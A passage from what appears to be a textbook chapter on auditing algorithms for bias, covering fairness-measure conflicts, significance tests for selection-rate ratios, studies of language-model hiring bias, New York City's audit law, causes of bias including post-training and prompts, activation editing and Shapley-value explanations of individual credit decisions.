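The scores are perfectly calibrated, yet a good payer in group B is two and a half times as likely to be refused as one in group A. The lender could match group A's error rates in group B by approving 256 of group B's good payers and 136 of its defaulters. Then only 65 per cent of the approved people in group B would repay, compared with 80 per cent in group A, so calibration would be lost.

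The conflict doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Let r be a group's base rate, t the share of good payers the lender approves, and v the share of approved people who repay. The share of defaulters approved is then

t × (1 − v)/v × r/(1 − r)

If two groups have different base rates, and a classifier has the same true positive rate and the same precision in both, its false positive rate must differ between them unless every positive prediction is correct. Alexandra Chouldechova proved a version of this in 2016, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan did so separately.

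American courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled about 45 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. The developer answered that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both statements could be true, because recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups. Those rates are based on arrests, so they may also reflect where police make arrests.

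When fairness measures conflict, the choice between them depends on who bears each kind of error and can't be settled by mathematics alone. Auditors should say which measure they favour and why. Missing data often limits the choice. An employer, for example, never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed, so hiring audits mostly use the selection-rate ratio, which can't show whether a gap comes from bias or from a real difference in qualifications.

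### How many cases an auditor needs

The *four-fifths rule*, from US federal guidelines of 1978, treats a ratio of selection rates below 0.80 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, calls it "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues note in *Auditing the Audits* (2025).

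Suppose an employer selects 48 of 100 applicants from one group and 60 of 100 from another. The ratio is 48/60 = 0.80, exactly at the threshold, and with one fewer selection in the first group it would fall below. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, an auditor divides it by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined (0.54). By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96. If the groups' true rates were equal, z would be that high in fewer than 5 per cent of samples.

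| | 100 people per group | 1,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 48 and 60 | 480 and 600 |
| Ratio | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| z | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| Probability of such a gap by chance | About 9% | Less than 1 in 10 million |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.62 to 1.04 | 0.74 to 0.87 |

With 100 people per group, the auditor can't rule out equal treatment. With 1,000, the gap is almost certainly real, but the true ratio could still be on either side of 0.80. It takes far more data to tell whether a ratio is above or below a threshold than to show that a gap exists.

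An auditor can estimate the sample size in advance. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. For rates of 48 and 60 per cent, that is about 270. For 48 and 50 per cent, it is about 9,800.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The lender in the earlier example refuses 100 of 1,000 people in one group and 150 of 1,000 in an equally qualified group, so it approves 90 and 85 per cent. The approval ratio is 0.94, well above four-fifths, although the second group's refusal rate is 50 per cent higher. The gap is statistically significant (z is about 3.4), but an auditor who reported only the approval ratio would miss it.

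### Changing only the name

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested human recruiters with matched résumés in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Résumés with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than similar ones with names common among African Americans.

Suppose an auditor sends a hiring model 1,000 pairs of résumés, identical except for the name. In 960 pairs, both versions get the same answer. In 30, the model selects only the version with a white-sounding name, and in 10, only the other one. The net effect is (30 − 10)/1,000, or two percentage points. *McNemar's test* ignores the 960 pairs that agree and asks whether the other 40 split more unevenly than coin tosses would:

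(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level, and a value of 10 or more would arise by chance about once in 600 tests. If the auditor had compared two separate groups of 1,000 people each, with selection rates of 48 and 50 per cent, the same two-point gap would have given a z of only 0.9. Pairing removes the differences between applicants, which otherwise hide a small effect.

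Some of the 40 flips may come from random variation between runs. If 35 of 1,000 pairs with identical names also disagree, most flips are probably noise. But noise is equally likely to favour either version, so it doesn't explain a split of 30 to 10.

The test assumes that the pairs are independent. A thousand pairs built from 25 résumés and 40 pairs of names contain much less information than a thousand different résumés, and an auditor who ignores this will report too much certainty. Names can also suggest age, religion or social class, so the auditor should use many names for each group.

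### Nine language models and a specialised hiring model

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compares nine language models with Match Score, a model that the researchers' employer, Eightfold, built specifically for hiring. The researchers used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. After software removed names, locations and contact details from the résumés, each model rated how well the candidate fitted the job. The researchers used each model's median rating as the cut-off and compared pass rates by candidates' self-reported race and gender.

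| Model | Accuracy (AUC) | Lowest ratio by gender | Lowest ratio by race | Lowest ratio by race and gender together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 0.928 | 0.689 | 0.673 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.938 | 0.640 | 0.647 |

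AUC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Eight of the nine language models fell below the four-fifths threshold by race, and all nine did when race and gender were combined. Match Score did best on both, though GPT-4o and o3-mini had more equal results by gender.

The racial gaps are too large to dismiss as chance, but not all of them favour white candidates. GPT-4o passed 76.6 per cent of Asian candidates, 68.5 per cent of white candidates, 65.9 per cent of Black candidates and 59.3 per cent of Native American candidates. Its ratio of 0.774 is the Native American pass rate divided by the Asian pass rate. The same ratio for Black and white candidates is 0.96.

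Real candidates also differ in experience, and this was not a paired test, so a ratio of 0.77 might reflect bias, differences in who applied for which job, or both. Anzenberg and colleagues knew which candidates had gone on to an interview, an offer or a job. They could have reported how often each model gave a failing score to these candidates in each group, but they reported only each group's overall pass rate. If employers had seen Match Score's ratings when choosing whom to interview or hire, that would also have inflated its accuracy.

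The cut-off also makes it harder to compare the models fairly. Ratings tied at the median counted as passes, so GPT-4o passed about 68 per cent of candidates and Llama 4 Maverick about 54 per cent. A more lenient cut-off tends to bring ratios closer to 1. The researchers worked for the vendor of the winning product, did not report group sizes, and tested models that newer ones have since replaced. Their result is a good reason to audit a language model before using it to screen applicants, but weak evidence that specialised models are fairer in general.

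### What audit software does

Three free software packages do much of the arithmetic for audits of this kind:

- *Fairlearn*, which began at Microsoft, calculates almost any measure separately for each group. It can also retrain a model or adjust its cut-offs to narrow a gap.
- *AIF360*, from IBM, offers more than 70 measures and a larger set of corrections, which change the training data, the training process or the finished model's outputs.
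- *Aequitas*, which began at the University of Chicago, produces audit reports. It compares each group with a reference group and flags gaps beyond a threshold that the user sets.

None of these tools can supply missing data about people's race or sex, or determine which measure suits the decision or whether a gap is justified. Some of their corrections may also be illegal. Fairlearn can set a different cut-off for each group, for example, but since 1991 US law has forbidden employers to use different cut-offs by race or sex in employment tests.

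All three need a table with one row per person and a clear outcome. An auditor can use them on a language model's hiring decisions, but not directly on the wording of its replies. In 2025, Dylan Bouchard and colleagues at the American health company CVS Health described *LangFair*, a package designed for such text. It takes prompts from the application being audited, swaps words that indicate race or gender, generates several replies to each version and compares their content and tone. A difference in tone is harder to interpret than a refusal, so someone still has to read examples.

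Other recent tools have narrower purposes. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe ITACA_144, their company's software for the audits that New York City requires. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes a method for checking individual decisions in recruitment software and sending suspicious ones to a person for review. It uses protected attributes such as race only in the audit, not in the scoring. With a language model, an auditor would have to repeat each comparison, because a single changed result may be noise.

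Most audits look at high-stakes decisions such as hiring and child protection. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) instead samples everyday activities that people might give to an agent. It also examines whether the size of a gap predicts which cases people think deserve attention, as auditors assume when they rank problems by ratio alone.

### New York City's mandatory audits

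The best-studied mandatory audits are those required by the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021). Employers in the city may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. They must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its detailed rules, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), took effect on 5 July 2023.

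Auditors must report selection-rate ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If a tool gives scores, auditors compare the share of each group above the median score. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool. The law doesn't cover age or disability. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

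The median can be a poor proxy for the employer's actual cutoff. Suppose half of each group scores above the median, but the employer interviews only the top tenth, which includes 15 per cent of one group and 5 per cent of the other. The official ratio is 1.00, while the ratio for interviews is 0.33. A technical critique also titled *Local Law 144* (2023) compared the measure with alternatives on theoretical examples and real recruitment data, and found that it can underestimate bias for reasons like this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that the rules do not specify whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process, or what access the auditor should have.

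Few employers have published audit reports. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found reports from 18. The title refers to a gap in the law, which covers only tools that outweigh every other factor or overrule people's conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet that description, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law or has decided that it doesn't apply.

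Gerchick and colleagues then spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of the 500 largest US companies. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.80, always for race or for race and sex combined. Some audits had little connection with real hiring, because the rules let auditors use test data when real data is too scarce. In at least one case, a random-number generator produced the applicants' scores. Other audits pooled data from several employers, so readers could not tell how any one employer had treated its applicants.

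Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75 per cent never reached DCWP. The department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the state's reviewers found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. DCWP accepted most of the recommendations. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) reports that the department has since taken a tougher line on enforcement in general under a new commissioner.

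Federal support for the four-fifths rule is disappearing. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing it are unconstitutional. The EEOC planned to withdraw them in November, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Employers can still be liable under the underlying statute for using methods that disadvantage a group without good reason. New York's rules have their own definition of the ratio, but they take their race and sex categories from a federal workforce report that the EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish.

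### How a test can miss a bias

Artificial prompts can hide bias that appears in real use. An auditor might send a model short, invented biographies when the employer sends full résumés with a job description and company instructions. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found in 2025 that adding realistic details of this kind revealed gaps between groups that simpler prompts had not. A test may also be unrealistic if nearly every candidate passes or nearly every one fails. If a model accepts 98 per cent of the invented candidates, few pairs who differ only in name can receive different decisions, however strongly names affect the model. The auditor can rerun the test with real, borderline files and see whether the gap grows.

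A proxy is a detail that indirectly reveals a person's group, such as a postcode or a women's college. Anzenberg and colleagues cite the Amazon recruitment model that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". A test that changed only first names could have missed this bias. The typical sign of a proxy is that a paired test finds no gap between groups, but real applicants with similar qualifications are selected at different rates depending on their group. The auditor can then change the suspected proxies one at a time.

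*Missing group data.* Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and those who do may not be typical. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 per cent of audits lacked this information for some applicants, and several lacked it for most. An auditor can calculate how much the missing data could affect the result. For example, the employer that selected 48 of 100 applicants from one group and 60 of 100 from another might also have 20 applicants whose group is unknown. If all 20 belonged to the first group, its selection rate would be between 48/120 and 68/120, depending on how many of them the employer selected. The ratio of the first group's rate to the second's would then be between 0.67 and 0.94.

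When Gerchick and colleagues accounted for missing data in the published audits, they found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.80 in the worst case, where everyone with missing data belongs to the same group. If applicants with missing data were distributed across groups like the other applicants, the figure was 28 per cent. Readers can't make this check unless an audit states how many applicants have missing data.

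Some groups in an audit are too small for their results to be reliable. New York's rules include a sample audit of 168 applicants, of whom four are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Three of the four score above the median, which gives the group a ratio of 1.00. If only two did, the ratio would be 0.67. By Wilson's formula, the 95 per cent interval for a rate of three in four runs from 30 to 95 per cent, so the ratio is almost no evidence of how the tool treats this group. Auditors are allowed to leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, which in practice often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

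A small group shows up in the results as a very wide confidence interval or a missing row, and neither is evidence of fair treatment. Pooling several years of data helps if the tool hasn't changed. A paired test can help more if names or other details in a résumé clearly signal the group, because the auditor can create as many résumés as the sample size requires.

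## Finding what causes a bias

An audit can show that a model selects fewer people from one group without showing why, and the right repair depends on the cause. Rewording the employer's prompt won't help if the developer trained the model to predict the wrong thing, and retraining the model would waste money if the prompt causes the gap. To find the cause, an investigator changes one possible cause, holds the others fixed and measures the gap again.

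| Possible source | How it produces a gap | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The model predicts a stand-in for what matters, and the stand-in is misleading for one group | Compare real outcomes for people with equal scores; train the same model on a different target |
| Training data | The data has few examples from a group, or reflects past discrimination | Count and read the relevant examples; retrain with those examples changed |
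| Post-training | The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant changes how it treats groups | Give the same cases to the model from before and after |
| Prompt and context | Instructions or background text change the decision | Add or remove one passage at a time |
| Proxies | A detail such as a college reveals a person's group | Delete the explicit attribute, then swap the suspected detail |

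Anyone who can query the model can test whether the prompt or a proxy causes the bias, but the other tests need material that usually only a developer has. A bias can also have several causes at once, so removing one may shrink the gap without closing it.

### The wrong target

The best-known example of a wrong target comes from American health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra nursing and appointments. At the hospital they examined, patients scoring in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

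The algorithm did not receive race as an input. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints the study beside a 2018 paper by Loftus, Russell and colleagues, who point out that an address can act as a proxy for race. The main fault in this case, however, was that the developer had trained the algorithm to predict the next year's medical costs as a stand-in for health needs.

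The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, partly because they had poorer access to it. An auditor who checked only whether the scores were calibrated for cost would have found almost nothing wrong.

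To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way and changed only the target:

| Target | Black patients among the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

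Nothing else differed, so the target must be why the proportion of Black patients nearly doubled. The manufacturer then confirmed the problem on its own data from 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active conditions than white patients with equal scores. Using a target that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

The new target could still understate some patients' needs, since a person who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to explore how the choice of inputs also matters. An extra input can improve a prediction of cost but make the choice of patients worse, for instance if it mainly reflects how easily someone can see a specialist.

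The researchers could find the cause because they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target as well as the patients' medical records. A newer tool, AEquity, compares possible targets using much less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a test of AEquity on the health-cost problem that used data from 1,024 patients, or 3 per cent of those available.

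### Comparing a model before and after post-training

A language model's target is harder to criticise in this way, because its training has several stages with different aims. Pre-training on a vast amount of text produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, then continues with training on preferences between answers and with reinforcement learning.

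Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 applicants from public labour-market data. They made eight versions of each applicant's résumé, which differed only in a statement of gender, race and disability status. Each model then made 70,800 choices between two applicants. The two also differed in qualifications, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effects:

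log(P(choose i) / P(choose j)) = Σ βₖ × (difference in attribute k) + effects of qualifications and order

For women, β was 0.119 across the 20 post-trained models, which means the models chose women 13 per cent more often than equally qualified men (e^0.119 ≈ 1.13). Between two equal candidates, the split would be about 53 to 47. The models chose Black candidates 8 per cent more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6 per cent less often than others. All 20 models favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates, but the direction of the disability effect varied among models.

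These results differ from those for human employers. In earlier experiments with matched applications, employers responded positively to Black applicants 32 per cent less often and to disabled applicants 41 per cent less often, while women had a 4 per cent advantage.

To find out where the effects came from, Wang and colleagues compared ten post-trained models with their own base versions. Each pair shares an architecture and pre-training, so these can't explain a difference between the two. Converted into percentages, the results are:

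| Effect on how often the model chose a candidate | Base versions | Post-trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Woman rather than man | +2.6% | +13.5% |
| Black rather than white | +1.9% | +10.1% |
| Disabled rather than not disabled | −3.4% | −8.3% |
| One more year of education | +2.2% | +10.2% |

Post-training clearly increased the influence of all three attributes on the models' choices. But the last row suggests a less specific explanation than the paper's title does, which is that post-training made the models more decisive about everything. The base models chose almost at random, so nothing about a candidate had much effect. Measured in equivalent years of education, the advantage for women barely changed (from 1.2 to 1.3), and the disability penalty fell from 1.6 to 0.9. The comparison is therefore good evidence that post-training widened the gaps, but weaker evidence that it taught the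 models a new preference about disability.

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their study whose data is fully open. They had a language model classify 110,295 safety examples from its fine-tuning set. Disability appeared in 4.6 per cent of them, gender in 5.8 per cent and race in 5.1 per cent. The gap was wider among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, where there were 34 per cent fewer about disability than about gender, and 40 per cent fewer than about race. This imbalance is a plausible cause, but they did not retrain the model with more examples about disability to see whether the penalty shrank.

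They also examined activations in the larger Olmo 3 model. They changed one label on an application, such as from "not disabled" to "disabled", and measured how far this moved the activations towards choosing that candidate. At the final layer, post-training had shifted this effect by +0.267 for women, +0.440 for Black candidates and −0.083 for disabled candidates. These shifts have the same signs as the hiring results but not the same relative sizes, since women had a larger advantage than Black candidates across all the models. Averaged over all layers, even the shift for disabled candidates was slightly positive, at +0.049. The measurements show that the model processes the three labels differently, but do not link this difference to particular training examples.

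*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) used the same kind of comparison and found a different bias. The study tested base and post-trained versions of ten open models from ten providers, signalling race and gender through names and age through graduation dates. Post-trained models were 3.6 per cent less likely than base models to call back older applicants, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten. In saved versions of Olmo 3, the change appears during supervised fine-tuning, the stage that also most improved the model's ability to judge qualifications.

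Post-training also made different companies' models agree more. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. After post-training, this share ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent depending on the demographic group. An older applicant could therefore face the same bias at several employers, even if each used a different model.

### Why counting the training data is not enough

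Counting how often each group appears in the training data can fail to explain a bias, as Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) show in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*. They asked four successive versions of a smaller Olmo 3 model to write stories about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying the workers' gender. The odds that the worker was a woman rose at each stage, to 2.31, 2.77 and then 3.14 times those of the base model. If half the base model's workers had been women, the last figure would correspond to 76 per cent women in the final version.

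In the fine-tuning data, however, words for women outnumbered words for men by only 7.7 per cent, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that the surplus is too small to explain the shift. Base models can't follow instructions well and received a differently worded prompt, which may explain part of the first jump. The three post-trained versions all received the same prompt, so wording can't explain the later increases.

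The choice of measure can also hide a change during training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) follows OLMo 2 1B, a much smaller model, measuring how often it prefers a stereotyped sentence to a less stereotyped one. The score stayed between 59.1 and 59.9 per cent from supervised fine-tuning through the later stages. An investigator relying on that score would conclude that those stages hardly affected bias, but the score doesn't measure hiring decisions or how a model describes an imagined worker.

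### Changing the prompt

An employer can test the prompt without access to the model's weights. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed the names on real résumés to signal race and gender, then asked models whether to interview each candidate. The prompts included a warning against discrimination. In this simple setting, the racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points for all four open models.

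The researchers then kept the warning and added a company's name and location, along with a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11. Across the study, realistic context produced gaps of up to 12 points, averaged over four versions of the warning. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

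The effect of one part of a prompt also depended on the others. When the prompt included Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. A stricter standard may put more candidates near the cut-off, where a small preference can change the answer. An employer should therefore test its exact prompt and repeat the test whenever it changes the wording.

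Meta's description contained phrases praising diversity, which might have led the models to favour some groups. Karvonen and Marks tested this by deleting all of those phrases and nothing else. The gaps remained about the same size, so the phrases were not the cause. The experiment did not show which part of the context caused the gaps.

In this case, the bias showed up only in the controlled comparison, not in the models' reasoning. The researchers looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name signalled a different group, and none of its reasoning mentioned race or gender.

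### Finding a proxy

A résumé can reveal a person's demographic group even without a name. Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymised résumés about membership of a college's alumni network. Some versions named Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others named Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly white. The models they tested favoured candidates with links to the historically Black colleges.

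That swap shows that the college affected the decision, but a college can suggest prestige, region or field of study as well as race. To check whether race was involved, the researchers removed information about race from the model's activations, using a direction they had found in unrelated examples. The gap shrank considerably. This is stronger evidence than the swap alone if the direction mainly represents race.

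### Editing race and gender directions

The method they used is called *affine concept editing*. It moves each activation to a neutral point between two groups:

1. Run prompts about each group through the model and average the activations at each layer. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Scale the result by how much each entry normally varies, then give it length 1. This is the direction u.
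3. Find the midpoint of the two groups along that direction: b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
4. Replace every new activation v with v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

The product v · u is the activation's *projection*, or its position along the direction. Suppose activations have only two entries and u = (1, 0). If the two group averages have projections of 3 and 1, the midpoint is 2. A candidate's activation of (2.8, 5) has a projection of 2.8, which is 0.8 above the midpoint. The edit gives

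(2.8, 5) − 0.8 × (1, 0) = (2, 5)

An activation of (1.3, 5) would also become (2, 5), so the two candidates would no longer differ along this direction. The second entry, which might reflect experience, would stay the same.

A simpler edit, setting the projection to zero, would give (0, 5), which lies outside the range between the two groups' averages. In early trials, zeroing the directions badly impaired the Gemma 3 models, while the midpoint version left them usable.

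Karvonen and Marks found the race and gender directions from short, artificial decision scenarios, then applied the edits to real résumés at every layer and token. The remaining gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. In settings that had shown no bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 per cent. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

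The edit is thus both a repair and a test of what causes the bias. If removing a direction closes the gap, the biased decisions depended on information along that direction. The edit doesn't show how training led the model to use that information in hiring.

### Internal differences that outputs may hide

Researchers can also look for group differences inside a model before they see any in its outputs. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (August 2026), Fuentes and Mueller studied how three small open models represent a user's expertise. They computed an expertise direction by subtracting the average activation for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" from the average for statements of long experience. They then added a detail such as the user's gender or income to 2,000 work-related questions and measured the projection of the models' activations onto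 this direction.

Strengthening the direction made the models' answers more complex. In a hiring task, strengthening it raised the smallest model's acceptance rate from 49.6 to 74.6 per cent and weakening it lowered the rate to 24.8 per cent, which shows that the direction can influence decisions. The researchers also report that expertise scores differed by race where the reading level of the answers hardly did. Gemma 2 9B had higher expertise scores for Black, Hispanic and low-income users, so the differences did not follow one familiar stereotype.

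The evidence for a hidden racial bias is weaker than this suggests. According to a caption in the paper, the differences by race and gender are not significant. The detailed results for the hiring task also show no significant differences by race or gender in acceptance rates or expertise scores. However, that test used only 111 résumés, and the intervals for the smallest model's acceptance rates extend about 9 points either way, so it could have missed a modest gap. The evidence for bias by income is clearer, because income also affected the reading level of the answers.

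*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, December 2025) tests whether a repair can remove stereotypes while keeping useful knowledge about groups, such as which names are common among Hispanic people. Shan and Mueller had Gemma 2 9B assign a race or gender to names and to professions. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that most influenced the answers about names, then switched those features off.

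For gender, this brought the model's answers about professions 6 per cent closer to an even split between groups and slightly improved its recognition of names. For race, it brought the answers 34 per cent closer, but name accuracy fell by about 2 per cent. The model's bias about professions is therefore at least partly separable from its ability to recognise names. Many of the features responded to formal or technical language rather than explicit mentions of a group, which suggests that writing style can also act as a proxy for group membership.

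The method did not work for every kind of bias. Shan and Mueller also asked the model which level of education each profession requires, and compared its answers with US labour statistics. Switching off the most influential features increased this bias by 75.5 per cent, because the model began to answer "bachelor's degree" for almost every job. Switching off features chosen for their correlation with education levels reduced it by about 31 per cent. The repair for racial bias succeeded overall but made the answers less even for some jobs, including janitor and carpenter. An average can hide such changes, so an auditor should check each occupation after a repair.

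### Objections to internal repairs

A direction may represent more than the protected attribute. A "race" direction found from names may also reflect age or social class. Karvonen and Marks's edits changed acceptance rates and MMLU scores only slightly, which suggests little general damage, but these measures might miss the loss of one relevant detail. A random direction can serve as a control, as in steering experiments. It would also help to test whether the edit changes decisions that depend on a legitimate qualification. Removing the attribute everywhere would be a mistake because it is sometimes relevant, as a patient's sex can be in a diagnosis.

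People also disagree about whether an internal difference is a harm if it never affects an output. Fuentes and Mueller argue that it could surface under hostile prompts or after further training. Karvonen and Marks's tests support some caution, because their models also looked fair at first, but adding realistic context had a large effect. Still, a difference in activations alone has not deprived anyone of a job, and it may be too small or too remote from the decision ever to do so. It makes sense to treat such a difference as a reason to run more realistic tests, and to call it a bias only if a gap appears in the outputs.

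Using group information to correct a model can raise legal questions. Loftus and colleagues note that equalising rates between groups can mean treating otherwise similar people differently, which the law prohibits in some cases. Affine editing seems easier to defend than separate cut-offs for each group, because it applies one formula to every applicant and needs no record of an applicant's group at the time of the decision. But it is unclear how a court would classify it, because the developer needs group labels to find the direction and chooses the edit for its effect on those groups. Changing a wrong prediction target is easier to justify. The health programme was meant for people with complex needs, and predicting illness served that purpose better than predicting cost.

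### What researchers have tested only on open models

The studies described here link language models' bias to post-training only in open models, because doing so requires comparing a model with its base version. The analysis of alignment data covers only Olmo 3. Karvonen and Marks tested their edits on two Gemma 3 models as well as Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Small 24B, and the studies of expertise and stereotypes used small Gemma and Llama models. For closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, the evidence comes only from their outputs.

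Developers of closed models could run the same tests on their own base versions and activations. Until they do, an employer that rents such a model can find out whether its own prompt or a suspected proxy changes decisions, but not which stage of training made the model respond that way.

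## Explaining one decision and checking the explanation

A refused applicant can't learn from group statistics why her own application failed. Suppose she earns £30,000 and has been in her job for one year. A lender's model gives her a risk score of 80, and the lender refuses anyone above 50. The lender could give her the model itself, if it is simple enough to read, or a breakdown of her score by input. It could instead tell her what would have changed the decision or, if a language model assessed her, pass on the reasons the model wrote. These explanations can conflict even when nobody has made a mistake.

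### Reading the model directly

Suppose that, for applicants like her, the lender uses this formula:

risk = 80 − 5x − 7.5t + 0.5xt

Here x is income above £30,000, in thousands of pounds, and t is the number of years in the current job beyond the first. For her, another £1,000 of income would take 5 points off the score, and another year in the job would take off 7.5. Because of the last term, the higher her income, the less each extra year in the job lowers the score, and vice versa. She can recompute her score from the formula, though she may still think the formula unreasonable.

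Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this *intrinsic* interpretability, because the designer keeps the model simple enough for a person to follow. *Post hoc* methods explain a model after training, often by building a simpler approximation of it. Mittelstadt argues that such an approximation is a tool for deriving explanations, not an explanation itself. Lenders use post hoc methods on models too complex to read, but applying them to this short formula makes the results easy to check.

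### Dividing the score among its inputs

Feature attribution needs a *baseline*, a case to compare the applicant with. Here the baseline is the average applicant, who earns £40,000 and has a tenure (time in the job) of five years. The formula gives this person a score of 20 and the woman a score of 80, so the method has 60 points to divide between income and tenure. Replacing only the average income with the woman's raises the score from 20 to 50, while replacing only the tenure raises it to 30. Replacing both raises it to 80.

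As with an agent's steps, the Shapley value averages over every possible order. For input i it is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and n is the number of inputs. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. Income adds 50 − 20 = 30 points if it changes first and 80 − 30 = 50 if it changes second, so its value is the average, 40. Tenure adds 10 or 30, so its value is 20.

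The lender could instead compare her with other people in her occupation, who on average earn £32,000 and have also been in their jobs for five years:

| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with her occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither of her values | 20 | 44 |
| With her income only | 50 | 50 |
| With her tenure only | 30 | 70 |
| With both | 80 | 80 |
| **Income's Shapley value** | **40** | **8** |
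| **Tenure's Shapley value** | **20** | **28** |

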